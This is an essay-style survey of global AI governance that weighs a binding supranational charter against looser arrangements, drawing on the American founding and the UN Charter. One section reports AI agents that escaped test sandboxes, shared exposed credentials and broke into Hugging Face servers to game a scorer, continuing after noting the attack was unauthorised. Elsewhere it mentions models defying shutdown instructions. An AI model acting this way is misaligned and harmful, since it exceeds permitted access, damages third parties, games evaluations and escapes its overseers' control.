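# Does global AI governance need a binding supranational charter? The case for and against federal-style world institutions

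## What a binding supranational charter would be

Global AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and agreements through which states and companies manage artificial intelligence across borders. Most of it is soft law, meaning declarations, standards and pledges that states or firms accept without a legal duty to keep them. Some lawyers, campaigners and politicians instead want an international body for AI whose decisions would bind governments and companies. A few of them take the 1787 convention that drafted the United States Constitution as their model. Critics answer that looser arrangements would be enough, or that a world authority over AI would itself be dangerous.

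A charter is the founding treaty of an international institution, and it sets the institution's powers, organs, voting rules and rules of amendment. A binding rule creates a duty under international law, but there may be no means of enforcing it. A supranational body can bind a member state even when that state votes against the decision. Most international organisations are instead intergovernmental, meaning that states decide together and no state takes on a duty without its consent. Governments usually defend this arrangement by appealing to sovereignty, a state's claim to final authority over its territory and people, free of any higher authority it has not accepted.

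Writers on AI use these words loosely. *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023), an early proposal for a world regime, lists the Council of Europe's work on an AI convention under "the supranational level". But that convention binds only the states that ratify it, so it is an ordinary intergovernmental treaty.

### Four properties of an institution

It helps to ask whether an international body's rules are legally binding, whether it can adopt decisions that a member voted against, whether its law applies directly to people and firms, and whether it can enforce its rules.

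An institution can have one of these properties and lack the next. The UN General Assembly regularly passes resolutions over some members' objections, but on most subjects those resolutions are not legally binding. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a binding treaty, but it works by consensus, so a single objector can stop a proposal. When its 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss autonomous weapons, nearly 100 states pressed for binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the delegates agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 that may or may not be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for a binding draft within a year, as Mother Jones noted in *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

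A confederation is a league of states whose common body can give orders only to member governments. A federation has a central government that makes laws directly for individuals and firms within a list of powers, while the member states keep all other powers. To restrain an AI company in San Francisco, a global confederation would have to order the US government to act, while a global federation could order the company itself.

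Enforcement depends on verification, the methods parties use to check that others are keeping an agreement, such as inspection, reporting and chip monitoring. Verification only reveals a breach, and someone still has to act on it.

A body could have all four and still lack legitimacy, which is the right to make rules for others, as distinct from the power to make them obey.

### A ladder of institutions

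| Institution | Binding rules | Can outvote a member | Reaches persons and firms directly | Can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | No power over states | No | No |
| White House accord of 2026 | No | No | Firms sign it, without a legal duty | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | On some matters | No, only through national law | Inspections, suspension of rights, referral to the UN |
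| UN Security Council | Yes | Yes, except its five permanent members | No, states carry out its orders | Sanctions and force, with members' means |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, in many fields | Yes | Courts and fines, with national authorities doing much of the work |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own courts, police and army |

The UN's scientific panel on AI has only a duty to inform. Under the General Assembly resolution that created it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years and write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. Their mandate excludes military AI. Governments that met at Bletchley, England, in 2023 began a similar exercise. Its latest report is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, for which 29 nations,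 the UN, the OECD and the EU each named an adviser, while the expert writers kept control of the text.

Even this panel met resistance. The Philippine daily Inquirer quoted an American official, Lovelace, who refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence and complained that the UN had not chosen the panel's members transparently. The panel has no authority, so the first complaint doesn't apply unless we read it as a worry about where such panels lead. The second is about legitimacy, and it can apply even to a body with no power.

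On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House that is "morally binding" but not legally binding. The commentator James Görgen objected in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Görgen is a hostile source, but The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* also describes the agreement as mainly self-regulation. Non-binding agreements can still gain some force in other ways. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and President Macron of France wants to make accepting its principles a condition of market access. Losing a large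 market for refusing would affect a firm more than many treaties do.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its member states to make or hold chemical weapons, and an organisation in The Hague inspects the plants they declare. The convention binds companies only indirectly, through the criminal laws that each state must pass. In 2021 the member states voted to suspend Syria's voting rights over its use of chemical weapons, but they could do little else except refer the matter to the United Nations.

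There it would come before the Security Council, which has fifteen members. A decision needs nine votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes it. The UN Charter obliges all members to carry out the Council's decisions, so a decision can bind a state that voted against it or had no vote. This is supranational power by any reasonable definition, but the Council cannot use it against the will of the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for AI, because both hold a veto.

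The European Union imposes duties directly on firms through laws such as its AI Act, and a large enough majority of its governments can often pass such a law over the objections of the rest. This brings it close to a federation as defined above, though lawyers dispute the label, and its members can still leave and must agree unanimously to amend its treaties. The American federal government has the further power to tax, arrest and imprison people without a state's help.

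### Four claims that people run together

The claim that AI needs global governance may mean that states must coordinate, or that they need a binding treaty, a supranational body or a federation. Each is a stronger claim than the one before it, and an argument that establishes one usually does not establish the next.

An article on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog starts from the observation that a language model trained in Silicon Valley can be in use in Nairobi within seconds. If so, Kenya has an interest in how a Californian company tests its models but no authority over the company. That gives the two governments something to settle, which is a decent argument for coordination.

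The case for a treaty has to rest on more than the speed at which AI crosses borders. Email crosses them just as fast, and engineers keep it running with technical standards that no state is legally required to adopt. Supporters of a treaty must also show that somebody would gain by breaking a voluntary rule, and that a legal duty would restrain them. The usual example is the AI race, in which each developer or state cuts back on safety or hurries because it fears that a rival will get ahead.

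The case for a supranational body needs a further premise. It might be that one holdout could spoil the result for everybody, or that the technology changes faster than governments can renegotiate their rules, so some organ must be able to change them by vote. Neither premise depends on how quickly a model spreads from one country to another. The case for a federation also requires that governments under orders would fail to impose those orders on their own firms, and that a single-purpose agency with power over the firms would not be enough. The Völkerrechtsblog article itself compares four models and settles for an intergovernmental organisation with a place for experts and civil society.

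Llerena goes further, using a different argument, and proposes a regime that would maintain and enforce safety measures. If a rogue AI endangered all of humanity, he argues, it would not matter which state or company had built it, so every state has an interest in preventing it. But a shared danger gives each state a reason to prevent it at home without being forced. The case for enforcement has to rest on something else, such as disagreement about the size of the danger or the hope of collecting the benefits first. Llerena gives one such reason when he writes that developers will adopt safety practices more widely if they expect their competitors to comply.

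A supranational charter can bind a member against its vote only if that member has first agreed to let it. If the weapons convention had allowed majority decisions at the Geneva talks, binding rules might well have passed. But the objectors included major arms producers, and international law does not compel a state to join a treaty or, generally, to stay in one. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

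Official proposals are often unclear about whether the rules would be binding. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The Brussels Times reported that he wanted it by the following year, with independent oversight. Such a framework could be a set of voluntary standards or a framework convention, a treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, as the 1992 climate convention did.

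### Who builds the systems, and what people fear from them

The debate is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some proposals concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the word can have either meaning in official US texts.

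Very few organisations build frontier models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the American share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most other states, including many rich ones, lack the expertise even to assess them. The supply of chips also depends on a few companies. Llerena points to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which dominates production of the most advanced chips.

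This concentration makes agreement look easier, because few parties would have to sign and inspectors would have few places to visit. It also means a charter without the United States and China would cover very little of what it was meant to govern, however many other states joined.

The feared harms are loss of control, misuse and concentrated power. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop them. The United Nations panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and it cited laboratory tests in which models broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The panel expects AI to give novices abilities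 in fraud, cyberattack and biotechnology that they would otherwise lack. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, says on a United Nations page that science cannot currently guarantee against catastrophe from either loss of control or misuse.

One fear about concentrated power is that whoever holds the most capable AI will escape democratic control. Guterres said in Barbados that power was passing from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and dpa-AFX reported his warning that two countries and a few companies have the capacity to turn AI into a weapon. But a world authority strong enough to govern frontier AI would also concentrate power, so anyone who argues for a charter on these grounds has to show who would control that authority.

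### The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, loss of control was largely confined to theory and laboratory findings. That July, AI agents run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a system that plans and uses tools to pursue a goal. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and intended to keep them off the internet and away from each other.

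The isolation had been failing for weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent left the first note for others on 12 May, in a shared service for installing software packages. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the same service to reach the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and resumed testing, and on 8 July the agents got out again. Two days later one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

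Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They already had the answers, but wrongly inferred that the scorer would check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Some agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but continued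 anyway.

This was a loss of control in a narrow sense. The agents were pursuing a test result, and neither account contains any sign of a larger aim. They also ran without the protections OpenAI puts on its public products. OpenAI still called the episode a "warning shot".

It is unclear how far outsiders can rely on these accounts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signals, and OpenAI's own report largely concedes this. The outside team had six days on site, read the logs with AI tools that it said were often unreliable, and accepted OpenAI's right to redact, though it reported no unexplained redactions that mattered to its conclusions. OpenAI also set the period under review, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7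 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say that the period began on 26 June but that nearly everything they read came from 7 July or later. On either account, it excluded the events of May and the agents' later seizure of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Other cases came out in the same months. Anthropic, a rival American developer, found three in which its Claude models reached the internet during security tests and got into real organisations' systems. In some of the year's incidents, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, the testers had left a route open while telling the model it was in a simulation. Görgen recounts that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

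The Hugging Face case is good evidence that a developer can lose track of its own agents, and that the outsiders who investigated did so by invitation and on the developer's terms. It is weaker evidence that an international body is needed, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, where a national inspector with a right of entry could have done what METR did and more. The argument for an international body depends on a forecast, which OpenAI also makes, that many other models, including open-source ones anyone can download, will soon be able to do what these agents did.

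## How the American states replaced a league with a federation, 1781–1865

The founding of the United States is the best-known case of independent governments giving up a league for a federation. World federalists cited it in the 1940s, long before campaigners for an AI charter did. The thirteen states first formed a league under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in March 1781. In 1787 a convention drafted the Constitution to replace the Articles, and it came into force in breach of the league's rules.

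### A Congress that could only ask

Under the Articles, a single-chamber Congress handled war, diplomacy and common debts for the states. Each state sent two to seven delegates but had one vote, according to the official text of the *Articles of Confederation* on GovInfo, so Delaware had as much voting power as Virginia, which had more than ten times its population. Major decisions, such as borrowing money or making a treaty, needed nine of the thirteen votes. The Articles required every state to abide by Congress's decisions, even those it had voted against, but Congress had no means of making a state obey and could rarely reach individuals directly.

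Money was the first problem, because Congress could not tax. It divided the sum it needed among the states according to the value of their land and sent each legislature a demand, called a requisition, to raise its share from its citizens. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2009), in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*, explain why this seemed sensible in 1777. The states had elected assemblies and knew local conditions, Congress had hardly any administration, and the drafters trusted the legislatures to do their part out of patriotism. James Madison of Virginia, who entered Congress in 1780, later called that trust mistaken.

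Historians still disagree about how badly Congress's requisitions on the states failed. According to Max Farrand's *The Fathers of the Constitution*, Congress asked for $10 million in 1782 and 1783 and had received less than $1.5 million by the end of 1783. The magazine Financial History (2017) puts compliance at roughly 50% in 1781 and 1782. These figures are hard to reconcile, though late payments and payments in goods may explain some of the gap. Compliance did not recover after the war. When Congress asked for $3 million in 1785, the legislatures of New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the demand, according to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*.

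The economist Russell Sobel (1999) thinks the requisition system does not deserve its bad reputation. He argues that Congress collected a larger share of what it asked for than the states collected of their own taxes, or than the new federal government collected of its taxes after 1789. This is a fair warning against judging the Articles by a standard nobody met at the time. But a collection rate only compares receipts with demands. Congress also needed an income that lenders could count on the following year, which it never had.

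In *Collective Action under the Articles of Confederation* (2000), the political scientist Keith Dougherty finds that the states paid large portions of their requisitions, although each could have left the cost to the others, and he explains this by local gains. A related study of troop requisitions, *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009), found that, with one caveat, states' contributions reflected their own interest in the army's protection more than a sense of duty to the union. Edmund Randolph, the governor of Virginia, complained that every state used the others' likely default as a pretext for not paying.

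The same thing happened with defence. In 1786 indebted farmers in western Massachusetts, led by former officer Daniel Shays, closed the courts and then marched on a federal arsenal. Cain and Dougherty (1999) conclude in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* that the states had the resources to pay for a national army but withheld them. Massachusetts put down the rising with troops that Boston merchants had largely paid for.

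### Amendments that one state could stop

Congress knew it needed an income of its own, and in February 1781 it asked the states for power to levy a 5% duty on imports. Amending the Articles required the agreement of Congress and every state legislature. Rhode Island refused, and the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024) dates the proposal's final defeat to December 1782. Congress tried again in 1783, after a committee that included Madison and Alexander Hamilton of New York proposed another 5% duty. The revised plan limited the duty to 25 years and let the states appoint the collectors, though Congress could dismiss them. By 1786 New York was the only state blocking the plan, and it would not give up control over collection.

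Merchants would have paid these duties at the port, so the duties would have given Congress a small power over individuals without turning the league into a federation. Mittal and colleagues think that if even one of the early amendments had passed, reformers might never have managed to make the case for a general convention. The Articles failed partly because they gave Congress no power to tax and partly because a single state could block any amendment. A league with a modest tax and a rule allowing, say, ten states to amend the Articles might have lasted much longer.

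Some reformers proposed punishing the defaulting states instead. *Coercive Powers Amendment* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2015) describes a 1781 plan, which Madison helped draft, to let Congress use armed force against a state that did not meet its obligations. In 1786, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group, Congress considered charging late states 10% a year and, if that failed, collecting the taxes itself. Congress adopted none of these proposals.

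### From Annapolis to Philadelphia

Virginia invited the other states to a meeting on trade at Annapolis, Maryland, in September 1786. Only twelve commissioners from five states came, too few to propose anything on trade. Instead, they used a clause in the New Jersey delegates' instructions that allowed discussion of other matters, and called for a wider convention in Philadelphia the following May. According to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The Annapolis Convention of 1786* (2019), Madison had been nervous about this route, but he and his fellow Virginian James Monroe agreed that serious reform would have to come from a convention. Congress endorsed the Philadelphia meeting, but only to revise the Articles. Every state except Rhode Island sent delegates.

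The Virginians arrived first and, while they waited, wrote a plan that discarded the Articles. It provided for a two-chamber legislature, an executive and courts. It also kept the use of force against a disobedient state, but within days Madison asked the convention to drop that provision. He said that using force against a state would look more like a declaration of war than a punishment. The new government was to make laws that applied directly to citizens, bypassing the state governments as far as possible.

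The delegates to the Constitutional Convention spent most of their first seven weeks debating how to divide votes in Congress among the states. Madison and the large states wanted representation in both chambers to depend on population, while the small states wanted to keep the equal vote they had under the Articles of Confederation. In July the convention settled on a House of Representatives with seats in proportion to population and a Senate with two members from each state. A law needs a majority in both chambers, so neither a majority of people nor a majority of states can legislate alone. The Constitution also bars any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

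The convention counted each state's population as its free inhabitants plus three-fifths of the people enslaved there, which gave slaveholding states extra seats on account of people who had no vote. Mittal and colleagues regard slavery as the real interest at stake in the dispute. They regard the quarrel between large and small states as nearly imaginary, because you cannot tell what people want from the size of their state. This may go too far, since delegates from Delaware plainly feared being outvoted on everything. But Congress has rarely divided by state size since then, and it divided over slavery for seventy years.

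Once the delegates had settled who would hold the votes, they agreed on Congress's powers rather quickly. The Virginia Plan would have let Congress legislate wherever the separate states were "incompetent". A committee turned that formula into a list of powers, which included taxing, borrowing, regulating foreign and interstate trade, coining money and raising armies. A final clause let Congress make all laws "necessary and proper" for using these powers, and the states kept all other powers.

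Madison also wanted Congress to be able to veto any state law. The convention refused and adopted the supremacy clause instead. The clause makes the Constitution, federal laws that conform to it, and treaties the supreme law of the land, and it requires state judges to apply them over conflicting state law. If a state taxed a merchant in violation of federal law, he could therefore bring an ordinary lawsuit, and a state judge would be obliged to rule for him.

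### Hamilton on why leagues cannot enforce their laws

Hamilton defended this change in Federalist 15 and 16, two of the 85 newspaper essays in *The Federalist Papers*, which he, Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the Constitution. Hamilton wrote that the Confederation's chief defect was the principle of "legislation for states or governments" instead of for individuals.

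Hamilton argued that a law must carry a penalty for disobedience, since without one it is only advice. Courts can fine or imprison a person but not a state, so a union that gives orders to states can enforce them only with soldiers. He did not expect governments to obey out of good sense. People in power dislike outside control, he thought, and members of an assembly feel less blame for a bad act because they share it. Each legislature would also judge a common measure by its local effects, with little knowledge of the wider reasons for it.

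Federalist 16 considers what would happen if the union did use force. Several states would usually default at the same time, and they would have a motive to defend one another. A large state could also look for allies among its neighbours or abroad. The union would need a big permanent army to win, and Hamilton thought the outcome would be either military despotism or, more probably, the end of the union. Congress would therefore not try force in practice, and the states would learn that they could default safely.

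Hamilton had another argument that depends less on war. Under a league, a state can defeat a measure by doing nothing. It can delay, plead poverty or pass a half-hearted law, and nobody can say exactly when it broke its word. If federal officers collect a tax directly, the state has to pass an openly illegal act to stop them. Its own judges may then rule against it, and its citizens can see what it is doing. This is probably the most useful part of Hamilton's case for anyone designing an international body, because governments that want to avoid their treaty obligations rarely say so.

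Hamilton accepted that independent nations can sensibly form an alliance for purposes that a treaty states precisely, leaving nothing to future discretion. Such an alliance would depend on good faith, and he thought the European treaties of his century showed how little that was worth. He was arguing against a common body that keeps making new decisions and expects governments to carry them out. His argument is much weaker against a fixed promise that each party can check. Even the requisitions, which were exactly the kind of arrangement he criticized, raised substantial sums without force.

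The federal government could apply its laws directly to individuals, but it still sometimes needed soldiers to enforce them. In 1794 farmers in western Pennsylvania attacked the collectors of a federal tax on whiskey, and President Washington raised nearly 13,000 militiamen to restore order. The militia marched against private individuals, not against a state, and Pennsylvania's government supported the federal side. The conflict ended in a few trials and two pardons.

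### Brutus on size and distant power

The Constitution's supporters labelled its opponents Anti-Federalists. "Brutus", an able writer among these opponents whose identity is still uncertain, published sixteen essays in New York from October 1787. He accepted a common authority for defined national purposes, but he thought the Constitution would in time reduce thirteen republics to one. He argued that the power to tax had no real limit, that the "necessary and proper" clause could be stretched to cover almost anything, and that federal law would override state law wherever the two conflicted. Federal judges, whom voters could not remove, would decide where federal power ended, and he thought they would have every reason to widen their own jurisdiction.

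Brutus also doubted that a republic could govern so large a territory. Following the French philosopher Montesquieu, he argued that citizens of a big country have such different interests and customs that their representatives would constantly quarrel. A few dozen legislators could not know the circumstances of millions of people, who would not trust distant legislators whose actions they could not follow. Without that trust, the government would need an army to enforce its laws. Brutus also warned that people who give up a power can rarely get it back except by force, so he thought it reckless to grant a large one as an experiment.

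Madison answered the objection about size in Federalist 10, arguing that a large republic contains so many interests that no single one can easily form a majority and oppress the rest. He answered the charge of consolidation in Federalist 39, arguing that the plan was a mixture of national government and league. The House represented the people and the Senate the states, and federal law acted on individuals but only within a list of powers. The University of Louisville's *On Federalism and the Nature of the Union* treats these essays as a theoretical defence of a new kind of federalism. Until then "federal" had usually described a league, and the Anti-Federalists complained with some justice that the Constitution's supporters had taken their name.

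Events soon proved Brutus right about the elastic clause. Three days before the Philadelphia convention ended, Madison moved to let Congress charter corporations, and eight of the eleven states voting rejected the motion. Within four years Hamilton, now Treasury secretary, had persuaded Washington that Congress could charter a national bank anyway, as a means to its listed powers. A list of powers restrains a central body less when its interpreters read it broadly.

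Brutus was less accurate about the pace of centralisation. Mittal and colleagues report that state and local governments spent over $450 million on transport improvements between 1790 and 1860, while the federal government spent $60 million, and that the states remained the dominant economic regulators until the middle of the twentieth century. The Anti-Federalists deserve part of the credit for the slower pace. Several state conventions ratified the Constitution only with a request for amendments, and the first ten, the Bill of Rights, followed in 1791.

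### Nine states out of thirteen

Article VII of the Constitution allowed conventions in nine states to establish it "between the States so ratifying". This violated the Articles of Confederation in two ways, because they required the consent of all thirteen states and gave the decision to the legislatures. In Federalist 43, Madison defended the breach partly as a necessity. He also argued that the Articles were a compact between sovereign states, and that when one party breaks a treaty, the others may declare it void. Every state had broken the Articles by then. Almost any group of states could use this argument to leave almost any treaty, but it is easier to accept here because in the end nobody had to act on it against a state that still objected.

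Under the Articles, any one state could block a change for all the others, but under Article VII's nine-state rule, a state that refused to ratify could keep only itself out. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788. Virginia and New York, which the union could hardly have done without, followed within weeks by votes of 89 to 79 and 30 to 27. By the time New York voted, the old Confederation was finished, and the state had to choose between the new union and none.

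North Carolina stayed out until November 1789. Rhode Island rejected the Constitution by more than ten to one in a popular vote in March 1788, which supporters mostly boycotted, and the new Congress began without it. In May 1790 the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island and demand payment of its share of the common debt, and the merchant towns of Providence and Newport talked of leaving the state. A state convention ratified the Constitution on 29 May by 34 votes to 32. Rhode Island had a legal right to refuse, but it was small and surrounded by states it traded with, so this pressure was far more effective than it would have been against Virginia.

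Mittal and colleagues argue that popular conventions, each voting on the whole text, gave the new government remarkable legitimacy. Americans soon fought bitterly over particular clauses, but the losers did not keep denying that the Constitution was law. But women, enslaved people and nearly all Native Americans had no part in choosing the conventions' delegates, and neither did poorer men in most states.

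### Neither anarchy nor hierarchy

In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that students of international politics wrongly assume that the only options are anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, and hierarchy, in which one authority commands. The American union between 1787 and 1861 was a third arrangement, a structure of mutual restraints that he calls "negarchy". The framers feared both war between the states and despotism at home, and a remedy for one could easily have caused the other.

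The early union lacked the monopoly of legitimate violence that a state usually has. Congress could raise an army but could fund it for no more than two years at a time, and most armed men belonged to militias whose officers the states appointed. In 1860 the regular army had only about 16,000 men. The states lacked the independence of ordinary countries, because they could not make treaties and needed the consent of Congress to keep troops in peacetime. Within the federal government, Congress, the president and the courts could each obstruct the others. By the definition used here, the union was a federation from the start, because it taxed and tried individuals directly. Deudney argues that a federation can apply its laws directly to individuals and still have little force of its own.

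He suggests the system may have lessons for the European Union and for nuclear weapons. It is an attractive model for people who want a common authority but fear a world state. It also depended on a balance of power between its members, and the Civil War ended it.

### What helped, and what it cost

The states already had much in common when the framers met. They had been colonies of one crown, they shared the English language and common law, and each had an elected assembly. They had fought a war together under one commander and owed its debts jointly. Congress had been meeting since 1774, so the convention was reforming an existing union. Deudney notes that when admirers of the founding later proposed it as a model for nations, the international-relations theorist Hans Morgenthau replied that it was essentially an event in national history.

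Outside threats also pushed the states toward a stronger union. Britain had closed its West Indian ports to American ships and held on to forts on the frontier, and in 1784 Spain shut the Mississippi to American trade. No state could deal with either power alone, since even Virginia, the largest, had only about a fifth of the population. By contrast, a union of the whole world would have no outside enemy, and some of its members would be strong enough to manage without it. The American union also made peace among its members partly by promising them land, which it took from the Native nations to the west.

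The Constitution won the southern states' consent by protecting slavery. Besides including the three-fifths rule, it barred Congress from ending the import of enslaved Africans before 1808 and required free states to return people who had escaped. Politicians later added an informal rule, which Mittal and colleagues call the balance rule, that free and slave states should be equal in number. Equality in the Senate gave the South a veto over any national law on slavery. Missouri's application to join as a slave state in 1819 caused a crisis that ended only when Congress also admitted Maine as a free state. California's admission as a free state in 1850 upset the balance, and attempts to restore it by making Kansas a slave state worsened the conflict.

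Mittal and colleagues stress that this framework let Americans settle their conflicts for three generations, and they treat the Civil War as a clash between incompatible visions of the union rather than a constitutional failure in itself. This is hard to accept in full, because the compromises kept the peace among people who could vote while the number of enslaved people grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. The veto that reassured the South in 1787 also ruled out peaceful abolition by national law.

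The Constitution did not say whether a state could leave. After Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to keep slavery out of the western territories, eleven states declared they had left, and he replied that the union was perpetual and their declarations void. Hamilton had expected coercing states to mean war and had recommended the Constitution as the cure, but under it coercion still led to war. He had partly foreseen this in Federalist 16, which admits that no form of government can always prevent or control a feud that spreads through a whole nation. Federal law applied directly to individuals, which let courts deal with smugglers and tax rebels but not with a bloc of states whose governments, judges and militias all took the same side.

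The Civil War killed at least 620,000 soldiers. It led to the abolition of slavery by the Thirteenth Amendment in 1865. In 1869 the Supreme Court ruled in *Texas v. White* that a state could leave the Union only through revolution or with the consent of the other states.

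## The UN Charter, the world federalists and the Baruch Plan, 1939–1958

Americans were recommending their Constitution to other nations well before the atomic bomb. Yoder, in *The United World Federalists*, quotes Theodore Roosevelt telling the Nobel Committee in 1910 that the Constitution was a useful model for "a species of world federation". The governments that made peace in 1919 chose a league instead. Most important decisions in the League of Nations needed unanimity, and members chose how far to carry them out. Japan, Germany and Italy left in the 1930s.

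Clarence Streit had watched this from Geneva as a correspondent for the New York Times. In *Union Now* (1939) he argued that no reform could save a league, because a body that acts only through governments has to wait for each of them. He wanted fifteen democracies, including the United States, Britain and France, to form a federation with a common citizenship, army, currency, market and post office. Other countries could join as they became democratic. Starting with countries that already had elected governments made the parallel with 1787 more plausible. It also left out Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union, so the union might have deterred them but would not have settled any disputes with them. In a review that year, George Orwell complained that Streit had ignored the hundreds of millions of colonial subjects whom several of his democracies ruled.

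### What the Charter took from federal ideas and what it refused

Fifty governments signed the UN Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945. Article 2 bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, but several later articles give it powers well beyond those of an ordinary league. Article 39 has the Security Council decide whether there is a threat to the peace, and Articles 41 and 42 allow it to order sanctions or military action in response. Article 25 makes the Council's decisions binding on every member. In 1945 a decision needed only seven votes out of eleven, provided no permanent member objected.

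Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but exempts enforcement measures. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Security Council could in principle treat events wholly inside one country as a threat and order the other members to act against it. Article 103 gives Charter duties priority over a member's other treaties. It loosely resembles the American supremacy clause, but does not require judges to set aside national laws.

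The veto in Article 27 exempts the strongest states from most of this. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is only recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. Smaller states attacked the veto at San Francisco. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated it, then tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show that defeating the veto would destroy the Charter too. The great powers had reasons for the veto beyond self-interest, since sanctions against one of them might mean a world war and the League had suffered badly from the absence of the United States.

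Members also kept control of the troops and money needed for enforcement. Under Article 43 they promised to negotiate "as soon as possible" agreements that would put troops at the Security Council's disposal, but they have never concluded one. The General Assembly divides the UN's expenses among the members much as the American Congress divided its requisitions among the states in the 1780s. A member that falls two years behind on its payments can lose its vote in the Assembly.

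Article 108 of the Charter requires two-thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and two-thirds of the members to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The amendment then binds every member, even those that voted against it. This threshold is easier to meet than the unanimity that the Articles of Confederation required, but any one of the permanent members, which have the most to lose from a change, can still block it.

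Critics of the veto won a promise in Article 109 that if nobody had called a conference to review the Charter within ten years, the question would go on the Assembly's agenda. A simple majority there plus any seven members of the Security Council could then call one without a veto, but its proposals would still need ratification by all five permanent members. In 1955 the Assembly postponed the conference until a suitable time, and it has never been held. Members have since enlarged the Security Council once and the Economic and Social Council twice, but they have not changed the veto.

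The framers of 1787 had overcome a similar obstacle by letting nine states go ahead without the rest. International law would not have stopped a group of countries from doing the same after 1945. But a federation that lacked either the United States or the Soviet Union could not have prevented a war between them, which was the war people feared by then.

### The federalist texts

Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, brought out *The Anatomy of Peace* in the same month that the UN Charter was signed in San Francisco. He argued that tribes, cities and duchies had all fought their neighbours until a common authority took over, after which the new, larger units fought each other. In his view, war comes from contact between sovereign units, whatever the character of their people or rulers. Treaties cannot remove that cause because they leave the units sovereign, so only a law above them would.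 In a passage that Yoder reprints, Reves told miners in Pennsylvania and the Don Basin that sovereignty mattered more to them than wages, prices or food.

Reves's theory fits the historical record only loosely. The American states went to war in 1861 despite having a common sovereign, and the United States and Canada have been at peace for two centuries without one. Reves could reply that a common authority makes war less likely overall, which may be true, but it is a weaker claim than the one he made.

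The bombing of Hiroshima that August gave him a large audience. It also changed the tone of the federalists' argument, as Yoder shows from the movement's pamphlets. They now argued that the choice was between world government and atomic destruction, so world government had to be possible. Cord Meyer, a young Marine veteran who became the movement's leader, called his book *Peace or Anarchy*.

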